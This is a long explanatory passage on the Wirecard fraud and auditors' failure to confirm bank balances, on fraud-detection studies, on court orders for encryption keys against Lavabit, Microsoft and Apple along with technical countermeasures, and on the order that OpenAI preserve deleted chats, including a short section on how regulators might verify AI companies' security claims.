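BaFin, the German financial regulator, responded to the first reports by banning investors from taking new short positions in Wirecard for two months from 18 February 2019. Short sellers borrow shares and sell them, and they profit if the price falls before they buy the shares back. BaFin had never before banned short selling of a single company's shares. It relied partly on a claim from Wirecard, passed on by Munich prosecutors, that short sellers and journalists were planning an attack on the company.

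In April 2019, BaFin filed a criminal complaint against two Financial Times reporters, Dan McCrum and Stefania Palma, and several short sellers for suspected market manipulation. Prosecutors dropped the case against the reporters in September 2020, about ten weeks after Wirecard filed for insolvency.

BaFin investigated short sellers' motives much harder than Wirecard's accounts. Its suspicion was reasonable, since some short sellers do spread false stories for profit, but a short seller's motive does not establish whether a story is true. BaFin did ask a private body, the Financial Reporting Enforcement Panel, to examine the accounts, but the panel had few staff and no power to search an office. BaFin also classified Wirecard as a technology company, so it directly supervised only the group's bank, and each authority could believe that another was responsible for the rest.

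Wirecard appeared to be a rare German technology success, and politicians wanted it to be real. After it collapsed, ESMA, the European Union's securities regulator, reviewed the case and criticised BaFin's safeguards for its independence, including its poor information on which of its employees held Wirecard shares. ESMA also criticised the level of detail in BaFin's reports to the finance ministry.

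### EY and the trustee's letters

EY, the firm that resigned from Supermicro's audit in 2024, had audited Wirecard for more than a decade and approved its accounts every year until it refused to sign those for 2019. A special investigator for the German parliament's inquiry later examined how EY had checked the partner business. The Irish Times' *EY audit failings on Wirecard laid bare in ‘dynamite’ report* quotes the finding that EY seemed to have validated the revenue "only indirectly through balance confirmations" from the partners and the trustee. The investigator also thought inconsistencies in those documents could have alerted EY.

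Under ISA 505, the international auditing standard on external confirmations, a confirmation is a reply that a third party sends directly to the auditor. A bank letter that the client forwards does not qualify, even if it looks genuine. The auditor chooses what to ask and whom to ask, and sends the request, so the client never handles the question or the answer.

The choice of third party matters as much as the route. Wirecard's trustee could claim to have deposited hundreds of millions at a bank, but only the bank could confirm that the money was there. After the collapse, the Financial Times reported that for three years EY had not asked OCBC, a Singapore bank where much of the cash was supposedly held, to confirm the balances directly.

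EY denies wrongdoing and blames a sophisticated global fraud, according to PYMNTS's *Wirecard’s Insolvency Manager Files Lawsuit Against EY in Germany*. In a statement carried by Stern's *Harte Sanktionen gegen Wirtschaftsprüfer EY wegen Wirecard-Skandal*, EY said it regretted not having uncovered the "collusive" fraud earlier. This defence has some merit, because if the client, the partner and the trustee are all lying, an auditor who compares their documents learns only that they agreed on a story. But that is the reason to ask the bank as well, since the bank would also have had to join the conspiracy to keep the fraud hidden.

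Even a request sent directly to a bank may not reach it if the auditor gets the address from the client. Russell Wasendorf, who ran the American brokerage Peregrine Financial, wrote in his 2012 confession that he had rented a post office box in his bank's name. Auditors and regulators mailed their questions to it, and he answered them himself. The fraud collapsed when his regulator switched to an electronic system that reached the real bank.

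### KPMG asks for what was missing

Under pressure from the Financial Times' reports, Wirecard's supervisory board hired KPMG, a rival of EY, on 31 October 2019. KPMG worked for six months and interviewed business partners in Dubai and the Philippines. But for the years 2016 to 2018, it did not receive the transaction data, the partners' contracts with merchants, or the bank statements and confirmations for the escrow accounts. Wirecard had no database of its own for this business in 2016 and 2017, so KPMG needed the partners' cooperation, which it did not get.

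KPMG received weaker evidence instead. It had to rely on screenshots from the partners' systems and minutes of quarterly talks to check transaction volumes, according to NZ Herald. Banking Day's *KPMG stymied in Wirecard investigation* describes management's attempts to delay the work. Some of the evidence may have been forged. KPMG wanted to see the authorisation for a €50 million payment in 2018 that had supposedly come from an escrow account. Police later found evidence that Stephan von Erffa, the head of accounting, had created documents about the payment in early 2020. He admitted the forgery but denied involvement in the wider fraud, according to The Irish Times' *Wirecard’s former top accountant admits forging documents* (2022).

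In April 2020 KPMG reported that it could not conclusively assess the confirmations Wirecard had sent to EY, but it made no accusation. Wirecard's chief executive, Markus Braun, called the report a "big step forward" and said there was no reason for "even the faintest doubts over account balances".

In *Key aspects of the KPMG report on the independent special review* (2020), Wirecard claimed that the partner revenues "have been verified", and cited balance confirmations from partners and trustees. KPMG could not establish that such documents were reliable. EY had warned Wirecard that readers might misinterpret KPMG's report without more context, according to ZDNet's *Auditor warned Wirecard KPMG report needed ‘context’ ahead of accounts scandal*.

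KPMG did not find the fraud, but it said publicly which evidence was missing. This disclosure probably made it much harder for EY to accept another set of letters for 2019.

### Two banks reply

By then the money had supposedly moved to two banks in the Philippines, BDO and BPI. When asked in June 2020, both banks said the accounts did not exist and the documents were fraudulent, according to Forensic Legibility's *Corporate Treasury Verification Failure Through Unconfirmed Trustee Account Balances at Wirecard*. That case study is anonymous, but the banks said much the same publicly at the time. Braun resigned on 19 June, and the company filed for insolvency on 25 June.

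Bank employees were implicated too. BDO said that one of its marketing officers had falsified a certificate, and BPI suspended a junior officer whose signature appeared on another. An auditor who visited the right branch could therefore have received a false confirmation from a real bank employee. Sending the request to head office was safer, because head office could check its own ledger and had nothing to gain from the lie.

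Checking the bank balance settled the matter faster than any of the earlier evidence had. Gill's emails showed what some employees in Singapore had done, which Wirecard could dismiss as a local problem. The newspaper's calls showed that certain customers were missing, but bad records were still a possible explanation. A bank balance either exists or does not, and investors could understand the result without trusting a journalist or knowing how third-party acquiring worked.

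### The trial in Munich

Braun, von Erffa and Oliver Bellenhaus, who ran Wirecard's business in Dubai, have been on trial in Munich since December 2022. The indictment puts the damage at €3 billion, mostly loans from banks that relied on the false accounts. Everyone in court accepts that there was a fraud worth billions, but they disagree about who committed it.

Bellenhaus has largely confirmed the prosecutors' account and calls the company's figures "synthetic fictions". Von Erffa denies being an accomplice. Braun says that the partner business was real and that a group around Jan Marsalek, the former chief operating officer, stole its profits without his knowledge. He points out that most of his fortune was in Wirecard shares. Marsalek fled in 2020 and is still missing.

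The judges have made it fairly clear that they do not believe Braun. The presiding judge, Markus Födisch, said in September 2026 that extensive investigations had found no sign of genuine partner business or of the theft Braun describes, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Wirecard-Prozess*. But no document has emerged that proves Braun's part in the fraud beyond doubt. finanzen.at's *Urteil im Wirecard-Prozess in Sicht* (2026) adds that the chat histories were gone from his phone when he handed it to prosecutors in 2020.

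Prosecutors are due to begin closing arguments on 10 December, and the court plans to give its verdict on 14 January 2027, after more than 298 days of hearings. According to Rhein-Zeitung's *Wirecard*, a report from the news agency dpa, acquittals are impossible at this stage, though the verdict could still be delayed. Braun has been in custody for almost six and a half years. A Singapore court jailed two former members of Wirecard's finance team in 2023, one for 21 months and the other for 10.

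### A small fine and a long queue of claims

In April 2023 the German audit regulator, Apas, fined EY €500,000 and banned it for two years from taking on new audits of companies of public interest, such as listed firms and banks, though EY could keep its existing clients. Five individual auditors received fines of €23,000 to €300,000, according to cash.ch's *Wirecard-Skandal*.

The ban ran until March 2026 and cost EY some revenue, but EY kept its reputation with at least one large client. By January 2026 the insurer Allianz had decided to propose EY as its auditor for 2027, according to cash.ch's *EY wächst in Deutschland trotz Wirecard-Sanktionen leicht*.

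EY may still have to pay far more in damages, because Wirecard's insolvency administrator, Michael Jaffé, is suing it for €1.5 billion. In December 2025 the Federal Court of Justice ordered EY to open its Wirecard files to him, according to heise online's *Wirecard scandal*. According to the ruling, published in WPK (2026), the magazine of the German auditors' chamber, the parliamentary inquiry's investigator could not understand how EY had approved the 2016 accounts without reservations and spoke of "serious failings".

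Shareholders have a harder case against EY. In October 2026 the same court rejected an attempt to bring their claims in a single model case, because Wirecard, not EY, had published the false accounts. *Wirecard-Skandal*, a dpa report on the ruling, reports that 1,076 investors had appealed alongside the lead claimant.

Investors can still sue individually. But the court indicated that EY owes them damages only if it caused harm intentionally and immorally, according to Schirp Schmidt-Morsbach's *Anlegerklagen in Sachen Wirecard* (2026). Carelessness alone would not meet that standard, and no court has yet ruled that EY met it. The firm calls the evidence against EY overwhelming, but it represents the lead claimant, so its view is a poor guide to how the courts will rule.

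### Germany's reforms

A German law that took effect in July 2021 ended the private accounting panel's role and gave BaFin the power to investigate company accounts itself, including by searching premises. BaFin's head had already lost his job, and its employees may no longer trade shares in companies it supervises.

Listed companies must now change audit firms after ten years. The law also raised the limit on an auditor's liability for ordinary negligence from €4 million to €16 million, while liability for gross negligence is unlimited. Auditors generally owe this money to the company they audited, not to its shareholders, so the change would have done little for the investors now suing EY.

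The reforms deal sensibly with divided responsibility and cosy relationships. They could do little about the failure to check with the bank, since auditing standards already favoured doing so. The best argument for rotating auditors is that a new one might have checked with the bank out of habit.

### Who usually finds large frauds

Wirecard fits a pattern that Dyck, Morse and Zingales described in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), ten years before the company collapsed. They identified who first exposed each of 216 alleged frauds that came to light between 1996 and 2004 at American companies with more than $750 million in assets. Employees accounted for 17% of detections, the media and industry regulators for 13% each, auditors for 10%, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices the stock market, for only 7%.

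Of the whistleblowing employees whom the researchers could identify, 82% said they had lost their job, left under pressure or seen their duties change significantly. Financial rewards seemed to encourage employees to come forward. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care, where American law often lets a whistleblower share what the government recovers, and 14% elsewhere. The reward may not explain the whole gap, since health care frauds may also be easier for staff to spot.

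*Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), a report by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), covers a much larger set of 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories, which ACFE members investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. Tips uncovered 43% of the cases, nearly three times as many as the next most common method. Employees supplied 55% of the tips, so their tips uncovered roughly a quarter of all the cases.

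ACFE also reports how losses vary with who took part in the fraud. The figures below are medians because a few very large cases raise the average to $1.46 million.

| Cases | Median loss |
|---|---|
| One perpetrator | $55,000 |
| Three or more perpetrators | $324,000 |
| Ordinary employees | $50,000 |
| Owners and executives | $475,000 |
| False financial statements | $1,000,000 |

A defender of separation of duties would expect losses to be larger with three perpetrators than with one, but the difference doesn't prove that cooperation causes the larger loss. Big frauds may require more people, and executives, who have access to more money, may also find it easier to recruit helpers.

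Neither collection is a random sample of fraud. Dyck and colleagues started from shareholder lawsuits, which leaves out companies that shareholders didn't think worth suing. ACFE relies on cases that investigators chose to submit, and 43% of them come from the United States and Canada. Most of its cases involve people stealing from their own employer. Only 6% involve false financial statements, the category Wirecard belongs to.

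### Fraud that nobody finds

More seriously, both studies can count only frauds that somebody detected. Suppose there are 1,000 frauds and 100 come to light, 43 of them through tips. Tips would then have uncovered 43% of known frauds but only 4.3% of all frauds. The same gap could distort the figures on collusion. If small frauds by groups usually stay hidden and only groups that steal a lot get caught, the recorded losses will overstate the typical loss from collusion. Large thefts by skilful groups who are never caught would have the opposite effect.

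Dyck, Morse and Zingales later tried to estimate how much corporate fraud goes undetected, in *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (2023). They studied former clients of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which had to find new auditors and came under extra scrutiny after the firm collapsed in 2002. More old frauds than usual then came to light at those companies. The researchers used the difference to estimate that only about a third of corporate frauds are detected in normal times. The estimate depends on Andersen's clients having been no more dishonest than other companies, which the researchers tested but could not prove.

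### AI companies without a bank to call

A regulator could check some of an AI company's claims with outside parties, as was eventually done with Wirecard's balances. If a developer says it gave an outside laboratory six weeks to test a model, the regulator can ask the laboratory when it received the model and whether that version was the one that went on sale. If the developer says how much computing power it used for training, the regulator can check the figure against the cloud provider's bills. The regulator should find the contact details itself and have replies sent directly to it, for the same reason that an auditor should. In the Supermicro case, fake servers allegedly got past inspectors who lacked this kind of evidence.

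For many of the most important claims about AI infrastructure, no outsider already knows the answer, as the banks did with Wirecard's cash. When someone copies model weights, the original stays where it was, so nothing is missing from the inventory. A promise that nobody has bypassed the approval rules, or that staff investigated every alarm, usually rests on the company's own logs. A careless safety test can produce the same reassuring number as a thorough one. To check such claims, a regulator would have to put its own people inside the company or have someone else repeat the test.

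Companies that commit financial fraud also tend to run out of money. Prosecutors say that Wirecard was losing money and survived on bank loans, so it had to keep persuading lenders, and eventually somebody wanted proof of the cash. A company can lie about its security without needing new loans to sustain the lie. The false statement could stay in its reports for years and do no visible harm until a stolen model turned up, and even then investigators might struggle to show where the model came from. Outsiders could well detect less than a third of such failings, but nobody has measured the share.

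Customers and suppliers would probably also help less. They supplied almost a third of the tips in ACFE's cases, often presumably because an invoice or a delivery looked wrong. But a customer who uses a chatbot cannot tell who has access to its weights. Short sellers would have reason to investigate a publicly listed developer, but mainly for problems that might lower its share price.

That leaves employees as the most likely source, as Gill was at Wirecard, and makes whistleblower law more important for AI than for payments. An employee's account may also go uncorroborated for longer. Gill's documents became more convincing when reporters could compare them with customer lists and, later, when two banks denied having the money. An engineer who reports that her company skipped a security review may have only an internal chat as evidence, on a system that her managers control.

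## Court orders for encryption keys: Lavabit, Microsoft and Apple

A company with honest managers and good auditors can still lose control of its keys, because a court can order it to use them or hand them over. Governments have made three different demands of this kind in public. A US court ordered the email provider Lavabit to give up a master key, the FBI obtained copies of customers' keys that Microsoft had stored, and American and British authorities ordered Apple to change its products. A safeguard that works against one of these demands may not work against another.

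### Lavabit and its 400,000 users

Lavabit encrypted the stored emails of its paying users so that, in theory, only the user could read them. It also encrypted traffic between its servers and users' computers with SSL, the standard method at the time, and held the private keys for that encryption itself. According to the appeal ruling, *In re* (Agee, 2014), Lavabit had only five key pairs, one for each email protocol, so disclosing a single pair could affect all of its estimated 400,000 users.

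On 28 June 2013, the FBI obtained an order to monitor one Lavabit user's email metadata, such as addresses and times but not the contents of messages. The court sealed the user's name, though a badly redacted document later pointed to Edward Snowden, who had just leaked secrets from the US National Security Agency. Ladar Levison, Lavabit's owner, led agents to believe he could decrypt the user's information but refused to do so.

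Two weeks later, Levison offered to collect the metadata himself for $2,000. He would deliver it after 60 days, or during that period when his schedule allowed, and wanted another $1,500 for daily updates. The government refused because it wanted the data in real time and could not check the accuracy of what he supplied. Its concern about accuracy was reasonable given his hostility, but refusing his offer left it relying on a key that could decrypt every user's traffic.

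Levison then let the FBI install its monitoring device, which could not read the encrypted traffic without the keys. On 1 August a judge ordered him to hand over the keys within a day. He produced an 11-page printout in 4-point type, much of it illegible. On 5 August the judge fined him $5,000 a day, and two days later Levison supplied the keys and closed Lavabit. By then the government had lost six weeks of data about its target. The closure also left all of Lavabit's other users without their email provider.

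The judge had found it reasonable to expect that the government would not collect other users' data, even though the keys would let it do so. Those users had signed up for an encrypted service and would have had to rely on the government's restraint.

The appeals court upheld the contempt finding in April 2014 without deciding whether the law lets the government demand a master key. According to Just Security, Lavabit had waived that issue by not raising it properly in the lower court. Levison's only relevant objection there was one sentence about compromising all the secure communications on his network, and he had no lawyer for part of the case. The ACLU of Virginia's *Challenge to Court Order for Encryption Key, In Re* describes the group's argument that the court had no authority to take the keys to monitor one suspect. The appeals judges never ruled on that argument, so the decision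 is a weak precedent for either side.

### What forward secrecy would have changed

In the older way of setting up an SSL connection, the user's computer encrypts a random secret with the server's public key, and both sides derive the connection's keys from that secret. Someone who records the traffic can decrypt all of it if they get the server's private key, even years later.

Forward secrecy prevents this by giving each connection its own temporary keys. The usual method, Diffie–Hellman key exchange, starts with two public numbers, a prime p and a base g. The user's computer picks a secret number a, the server picks a secret number b, and they send each other

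A = gᵃ mod p and B = gᵇ mod p

where "mod p" means the remainder after dividing by p. Both can now work out the same shared secret:

s = Bᵃ mod p = Aᵇ mod p

With p = 23, g = 5, a = 6 and b = 15, the computer sends 8, the server sends 19, and both get 2. An eavesdropper sees 23, 5, 8 and 19 and needs a or b to calculate the shared result. Finding either is easy with numbers this small but impractical with a prime hundreds of digits long. The server uses its permanent key only to sign B, which proves that B came from the real server. Once both sides delete their temporary secrets, the permanent key cannot decrypt a recording of the connection.

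If every Lavabit connection had worked this way, the keys would not have decrypted any traffic recorded earlier, and the FBI would have learned little by using its device to listen to new traffic. To exploit the keys, agents would have had to place a machine between Lavabit and its users and impersonate the server, which is harder than listening and more likely to be noticed.

Forward secrecy would not have protected Levison from a court order, because the government could still have demanded other help. He had already told the government that he could collect the metadata himself. Forward secrecy has since become standard, and TLS 1.3, the 2018 version of the protocol that replaced SSL, no longer allows the older way of exchanging a secret.

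### Microsoft's stored recovery keys

BitLocker, Microsoft's disk encryption, is on by default in many Windows computers. A recovery key unlocks the disk if the owner cannot get in. Microsoft encourages people to save this key to their online Microsoft account, as CyberInsider explains. Microsoft can then read the key too.

In early 2025 the FBI served Microsoft with a warrant for the encryption keys to three laptops. The FBI was investigating an alleged fraud involving pandemic unemployment benefits in Guam, according to HotHardware's *Microsoft Gave BitLocker Encryption Keys To The FBI, Report Claims*. Microsoft handed over the keys in the first publicly known case of its kind, which Forbes reported in January 2026. The defendant has pleaded not guilty.

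Microsoft says it receives about 20 requests a year for BitLocker keys and often cannot help because the user never uploaded a key. TechRepublic's *Microsoft Shared BitLocker Keys With FBI, Raising Privacy Fears* quotes a forensic expert at ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency, who told a court in 2025 that the agency did not have the tools to break into BitLocker devices. Whether police can read a seized laptop may therefore depend on whether its key was uploaded to Microsoft, through a setting the owner may never have looked at.

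This demand was far narrower than the one in Lavabit's case. Each key opens one disk, and handing it over doesn't make other customers' disks less secure. The greater danger is Microsoft's collection of keys, which any government with power over the company can ask for and which would be valuable to thieves. Jennifer Granick of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) was particularly worried about similar demands from governments with poor human rights records.

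An owner can keep the key on a thumb drive instead, at the risk of losing the drive. An AI company makes the same choice when it decides where to keep the backup keys for its model weights. If a cloud provider has a usable copy, a court can order the provider to hand it over, and a gag order could stop the provider from telling the company.

### Apple and the San Bernardino iPhone

In December 2015, a married couple killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California. The FBI recovered an iPhone that one of them had used for work but couldn't unlock it. Apple had no key to hand over, because the phone derived its encryption key from the passcode and a secret built into its chip.

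In February 2016 a magistrate judge ordered Apple to write a special version of the iPhone's operating system. This version would stop the phone from erasing its data after ten wrong passcodes, remove the delays between guesses and let the FBI enter guesses electronically. Apple also had to sign the software, because the phone would not run it otherwise. At about 80 milliseconds per guess, the FBI could have tried all 10,000 four-digit passcodes in about 13 minutes, or a million six-digit ones in about 22 hours.

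The judge relied on the All Writs Act of 1789, which gives federal courts general power to issue orders that support their work. The government stressed that Apple could keep the software on its premises and make it run only on this phone. Apple replied that a court could not force its engineers to weaken their own product, and that prosecutors across the country would ask for the same thing. Two weeks after the order, another magistrate judge refused a similar request in a New York drug case.

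No higher court settled the disagreement. In March the government said it had got into the phone with an outside party's help, and it withdrew its request. The case still showed that a company can face a court order over its signing key even if it holds no decryption key. An AI developer is in a similar position if its servers accept any software that it signs.

### Britain's notice on iCloud backups

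Apple protects data in iCloud, its online storage service, in two ways. Under Standard Data Protection, Apple keeps a set of keys, so it can restore a user's backup and decrypt it for the police. Under the optional Advanced Data Protection (ADP), only the user has the keys for most categories of data. Computer Weekly's *Apple’s appeal to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal over the UK’s encryption ‘backdoor’* points out that Apple can honestly answer a warrant for an ADP user's data by saying it cannot comply.

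Under Britain's Investigatory Powers Act 2016, the Home Secretary can issue a technical capability notice, which obliges a company to build and maintain the means to comply with future warrants. This can include removing encryption that the company itself applied. Surveillance itself still requires a warrant. Before issuing a notice, the Home Secretary must consult the company, conclude that the notice is necessary and proportionate, and get a judicial commissioner's approval. The company can ask for a review and then appeal to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, a specialist court, but must not disclose the notice without permission.

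Apple received such a notice in January 2025. The Washington Post disclosed it on 7 February in an article that The Philadelphia Inquirer also ran, as *U.K. orders Apple to let it spy on users’ encrypted accounts* (2025). The Post's sources described a demand for access to anything any Apple user worldwide had uploaded. Later that month, Apple stopped offering ADP to new users in Britain. According to IBTimes UK's *Apple Fights Secret UK Government Backdoor Order as Britons Lose Access*, the change affects backups, photos and notes, while iMessage, FaceTime and health data remain end-to-end encrypted. Apple repeated that it had never built a "backdoor or master key" and never would.

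Apple avoided writing the software by withdrawing the feature. But new British users now have Standard Data Protection, so Apple can decrypt their backups when served with a warrant. The Home Office therefore gained much of the access it apparently wanted within Britain. The withdrawal did not satisfy the reported demand for data from other countries.

In a decision of 27 August 2025, the tribunal outlined the notice without confirming that it existed. It used "assumed facts", which it treats as true so that lawyers can argue about the law in public. Computer Weekly's *Home Office ‘backdoor’ seeks worldwide access to Apple iCloud users’ data* reports that, on these facts, the notice covered iCloud users everywhere and included data outside ADP. It did not allow bulk interception, so agencies would need targeted warrants, though one warrant could cover many people in a single investigation.

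The Trump administration had objected to letting Britain read Americans' data. On 19 August 2025, Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop the demand. But according to Ars Technica's *UK once again demands backdoor to Apple’s encrypted cloud storage* (2025), the Home Office issued a second notice in early September, this time only for British users' data. Some later reports date the notice to July. The tribunal dismissed Apple's first claim because of a "change of circumstances", and Apple brought a second one in July 2026.

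### The fight over admitting that the notice exists

The government initially wanted to keep even the court case secret, and asked the tribunal not to list a hearing in March 2025. Singh and Johnson (2025) refused in *Apple Inc v Secretary of State for the Home Department*, writing that holding a hearing entirely in secret would be a "truly extraordinary step". In April they allowed publication of the parties' names and the subject of the case.

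The government still would neither confirm nor deny that it had issued a notice. This policy works only if officials apply it consistently, because if they deny only false claims, people can treat their silence as an admission. In February 2026 the information regulator upheld the Home Office's refusal to tell a member of the public whether it held information about the notice (ICO, *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)*, 2026).

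By the next tribunal hearing, in September 2026, the secret was widely known. Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson (2026) list articles citing Home Office sources and senior British officials, along with a post by Gabbard with more than three million views. They also quote a letter in which two members of the US Congress wrote that Britain had let Apple brief the vice-president and the attorney general but had forbidden it to discuss the details with Congress.

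On 19 November 2026 the three judges confirmed that the Home Secretary had given Apple a notice. According to a barristers' summary, *Julian Milford KC, Christopher Knight KC and Raphael Hogarth in Apple case* (Crane, 2026), they inferred that the government had authorised press briefings. The government had therefore already departed from its own policy, and it failed to show that confirming the notice would damage national security.

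Keenan and Basri (2026), in *The Ticker Tape*, call this the first time a court has confirmed a specific surveillance-related order against the British government's wishes. They connect it to an earlier case in which the Security Service gave false evidence. After that case, anyone relying on "neither confirm nor deny" had to tell the court about possible departures from it.

The victory is limited, because the contents of the notice are still secret and the tribunal issued two further judgments that the public cannot read. The notice remains in force, and ADP is still unavailable to British users who had not switched it on before Apple withdrew it. The tribunal has not yet decided whether the notice is lawful, and the parties are aiming for a hearing in the first half of 2027.

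Apple makes five arguments against the notice, according to the Swiss retailer Digitec's *iCloud backdoor*. It says that Britain cannot order interception abroad, that the government cannot dictate which security features a company offers, that the Home Office did not consult properly, that the notice interferes disproportionately with human rights, and that the government is treating Apple differently from other technology companies.

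Apple benefited from leaks and from the US government's support. A small company that received the same notice might have had neither, and the public might never have learned of its case.

### Which orders the technical replies defeat

Engineers have several ways to make an order harder to carry out. The table covers each one, assuming that it works as designed and that the company adopted it before any order arrived.

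| Technical reply | Order for a key or stored data | Order to change the product |
|---|---|---|
| Never holding the key | Defeats it | Does not stop it |
| Destroying administrators' credentials | Defeats it if those credentials were the only way in | Does not stop it if the company can still update the system |
| Sharing a key across countries | Defeats it if too few holders are within the court's reach | Does not stop it |
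| Public logs of released software | Does not stop it | Makes a secret change visible |
| Confidential computing | Defeats an order to the machine's operator, but not to someone with another copy | Lets users refuse unapproved software, unless someone changes their devices too |

Apple can give the first reply for data protected by ADP, and Microsoft can give it for a BitLocker key that the owner never uploaded. The British notice shows that a government can then order the company to obtain the ability it lacks. An AI developer can't give the first reply for its own weights, because it needs to decrypt them to run the model.

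Destroying administrators' credentials works in a similar way. If nobody has a password that opens a running server, a court cannot compel anyone to log in. Administrators also lose a way to repair the machine, so the approach suits servers that a company can wipe and replace. But as long as the company can sign updates, it can use one to create a new administrator account. Giving up updates as well would leave security flaws that nobody could fix. As with a wipe code, destroying the credentials after an order arrives may be a crime.

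### Key shares in several countries

A company could use a three-of-five threshold scheme, which splits a key among five holders and requires any three of them to use it, and choose holders in five different countries. A court that can compel only one holder would get a share that is useless on its own. Investigators would have to persuade authorities in two more countries, where someone might ask why they wanted a key that protects thousands of other people.

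Like the root key's volunteers, the holders need different employers, because a court can order a parent company to instruct its staff abroad. American law already requires providers to disclose data under their control even when they store it in another country. The choice of countries matters just as much. Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand have shared intelligence for decades, so five holders in those countries might all fail from a single cause.

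Even independent holders cannot protect data once they have approved its release. A government could order the company to make the receiving system secretly keep a copy of the data, and the holders would unknowingly go on approving ordinary requests. Key shares held across borders, like outside approvers, are therefore best suited to rare actions, such as using a backup key or a master signing key.

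### Public logs of released software

A transparency log is a public list that allows new entries but makes it obvious if anyone changes or removes an old one. For each software release, the company adds a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. The log combines the hashes in pairs, then does the same with the results, until a single hash covers the whole list. To prove that one release is among a million, the company supplies only about 20 hashes, because 2²⁰ is roughly a million.

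A phone can reject any update without this proof. Outsiders also need to compare their copies of the top hash, because otherwise the company could show one list to a suspect and a different one to everyone else.

If the San Bernardino phone had required such a proof, Apple could not have run the software the FBI wanted without leaving a public entry. The check would have had to be in the permanent code that runs when the phone starts, because otherwise the special software could have left it out. The FBI sought the order openly, so publicity would not have bothered it.

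A log would be more useful against a notice that relies on secrecy. A gag order can stop a company from explaining a strange release, but it cannot hide the release from people who watch the log. The government could order the company to switch the log off, but those people would notice that it had stopped. But the log shows only that the software changed. Somebody still has to check the release for a backdoor, which may take months if the change is small.

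### Confidential computing and Apple's Private Cloud Compute

An AI model needs a user's question in readable form to answer it, so end-to-end encryption like that of Apple's Advanced Data Protection (ADP) cannot protect the question while a server is working on it. Confidential computing offers partial protection. The processor encrypts its memory with a key that the machine's operator cannot read, and attestation lets the user's device check the server's software before sending anything. If a court orders the cloud provider to produce data from the running machine, the provider should be able to hand over only encrypted memory.

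Apple announced a related design called Private Cloud Compute in June 2024. It processes AI requests that are too demanding for an iPhone on servers with Apple's own chips. The phone first checks the servers' proof that they are running software listed in a public log, then encrypts the request so that only those servers can read it. The servers are supposed to delete the request after answering it, and they have no general remote login for administrators. An outside relay hides the user's internet address, which makes it harder for Apple to send one person's requests to a tampered server.

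Investigators with an order like the one Microsoft received should therefore find no stored requests. They would also recover little past data with an order like Levison's, provided the servers delete what they process. Researchers can test part of that claim because Apple lets them examine the server software.

An order to change the product could still succeed. Britain could demand new server software that keeps a copy of each request. If Apple signed the software and added it to the log, phones would accept it. Researchers might spot the change and warn users, but by then the servers could have copied many requests. Apple could also change the iPhone's software to skip the check. Apple designs the chips, signs the software and publishes the log, so one order to Apple could cover all three.

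Apple could reduce that risk by letting independent organisations, preferably in different countries, run the log and requiring their signatures before a phone accepts new server software. A government could send orders to those organisations too, but it would have to approach several of them. As with ADP, Apple's last resort would be to withdraw the service.

Confidential computing also protects model weights only partly. It may prevent a cloud provider from copying a developer's weights, whether for itself or under a court order. It does not protect against an order to the developer, which has its own copy. A government that controls the building could also attempt the physical attacks on hardware that worried Anthropic's critic.

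### The dispute over lawful access

Governments argue that police have long been able to search a house or read stored letters with a judge's permission, and that a company can end that ability by redesigning its product, without anyone voting on it. A Home Office spokesperson quoted by Computer Weekly said that notices allow Britain to "maintain existing and long-standing" capabilities against terrorism and serious crime as technology changes. The British government also cites child sexual abuse and insists that the law has strict safeguards, according to the journalist Singh in *Why Apple is challenging UK govt's demand for access*. A notice needs a judicial commissioner's approval, and each later search needs its own warrant.

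The BitLocker case supports part of this argument, because it suggests that strong encryption can prevent investigators with a valid warrant from reading the data on a seized laptop. Microsoft's estimate of 20 requests a year is one of the few public numbers in the debate, but it does not show how many investigations failed because there was no key to request.

Security researchers reply that a way into encrypted data works for anyone who gains control of it. Requiring the police to get a warrant does not stop a foreign intelligence service that has broken into Apple. The best evidence for the researchers' view is a breach that US authorities disclosed in 2024, in which hackers linked to China broke into American telecoms networks and copied some of the information the companies had gathered under court orders.

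Critics also expect other governments to copy Britain. In *UK Is Ordering Apple to Break Its Own Encryption* (Schneier, 2025), the cryptographer Bruce Schneier noted that Australia has a law that would let it make the same demand, and that the British order might cover anyone who visits the country. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, argued that limiting the second notice to British users does not make it any better (EFF, 2025).

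That goes too far, because an order covering one country exposes far fewer people than one covering the world. The claim that any access will lead to disaster is also too strong. Apple has held keys to many customers' backups for years under Standard Data Protection, and there is no public sign that anyone has stolen them. But those customers could choose ADP if they needed stronger protection. The British notice led Apple to remove that option, including for people with good reason to want it, such as a dissident or an AI engineer whom a foreign state is trying to blackmail.

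The governments' case is strongest for demanding one recovery key under a warrant, because releasing it affects only one disk. Their case is much weaker for a master key or a change to a product, because both endanger people who are not suspected of anything.

Police can also break into a particular suspect's device, as the FBI eventually did in San Bernardino. This is expensive and does not always work, and agencies may not have the tools, as the ICE expert's statement shows. It also gives governments a reason to keep quiet about security flaws that Apple could otherwise fix. But breaking in takes effort for each device, which limits how many people the police can search, and it does not require a company to build a way into everyone else's data.

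## Orders to AI companies and data centres: OpenAI's chat logs and secret assistance laws

In 2025 an American court hearing a civil lawsuit ordered OpenAI to keep conversations that ChatGPT users had deleted. Most of those users had nothing to do with the case, but they could learn about the order because OpenAI was free to criticize it publicly. A company that has to help an intelligence agency usually can't tell its customers.

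### The order to keep deleted chats

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for copying millions of its articles to build AI models, and other news organisations later joined the litigation. They wanted to use ChatGPT's logs to show how often the chatbot reproduced their work. But OpenAI normally erased a chat within 30 days of a user deleting it, so some of the evidence might have been disappearing.

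Ona Wang, the magistrate judge supervising the exchange of evidence, refused in January 2025 to make OpenAI save everything. She asked whether it could set aside or anonymise the chats that users wanted deleted. OpenAI resisted, citing its users' wishes and privacy laws around the world. By May it had not told her whether it would keep any of this data voluntarily, and the news organisations had given her reason to think there was a lot of it. Wang's *Order* (2025) of 13 May therefore required OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted", even if a privacy law required deletion.

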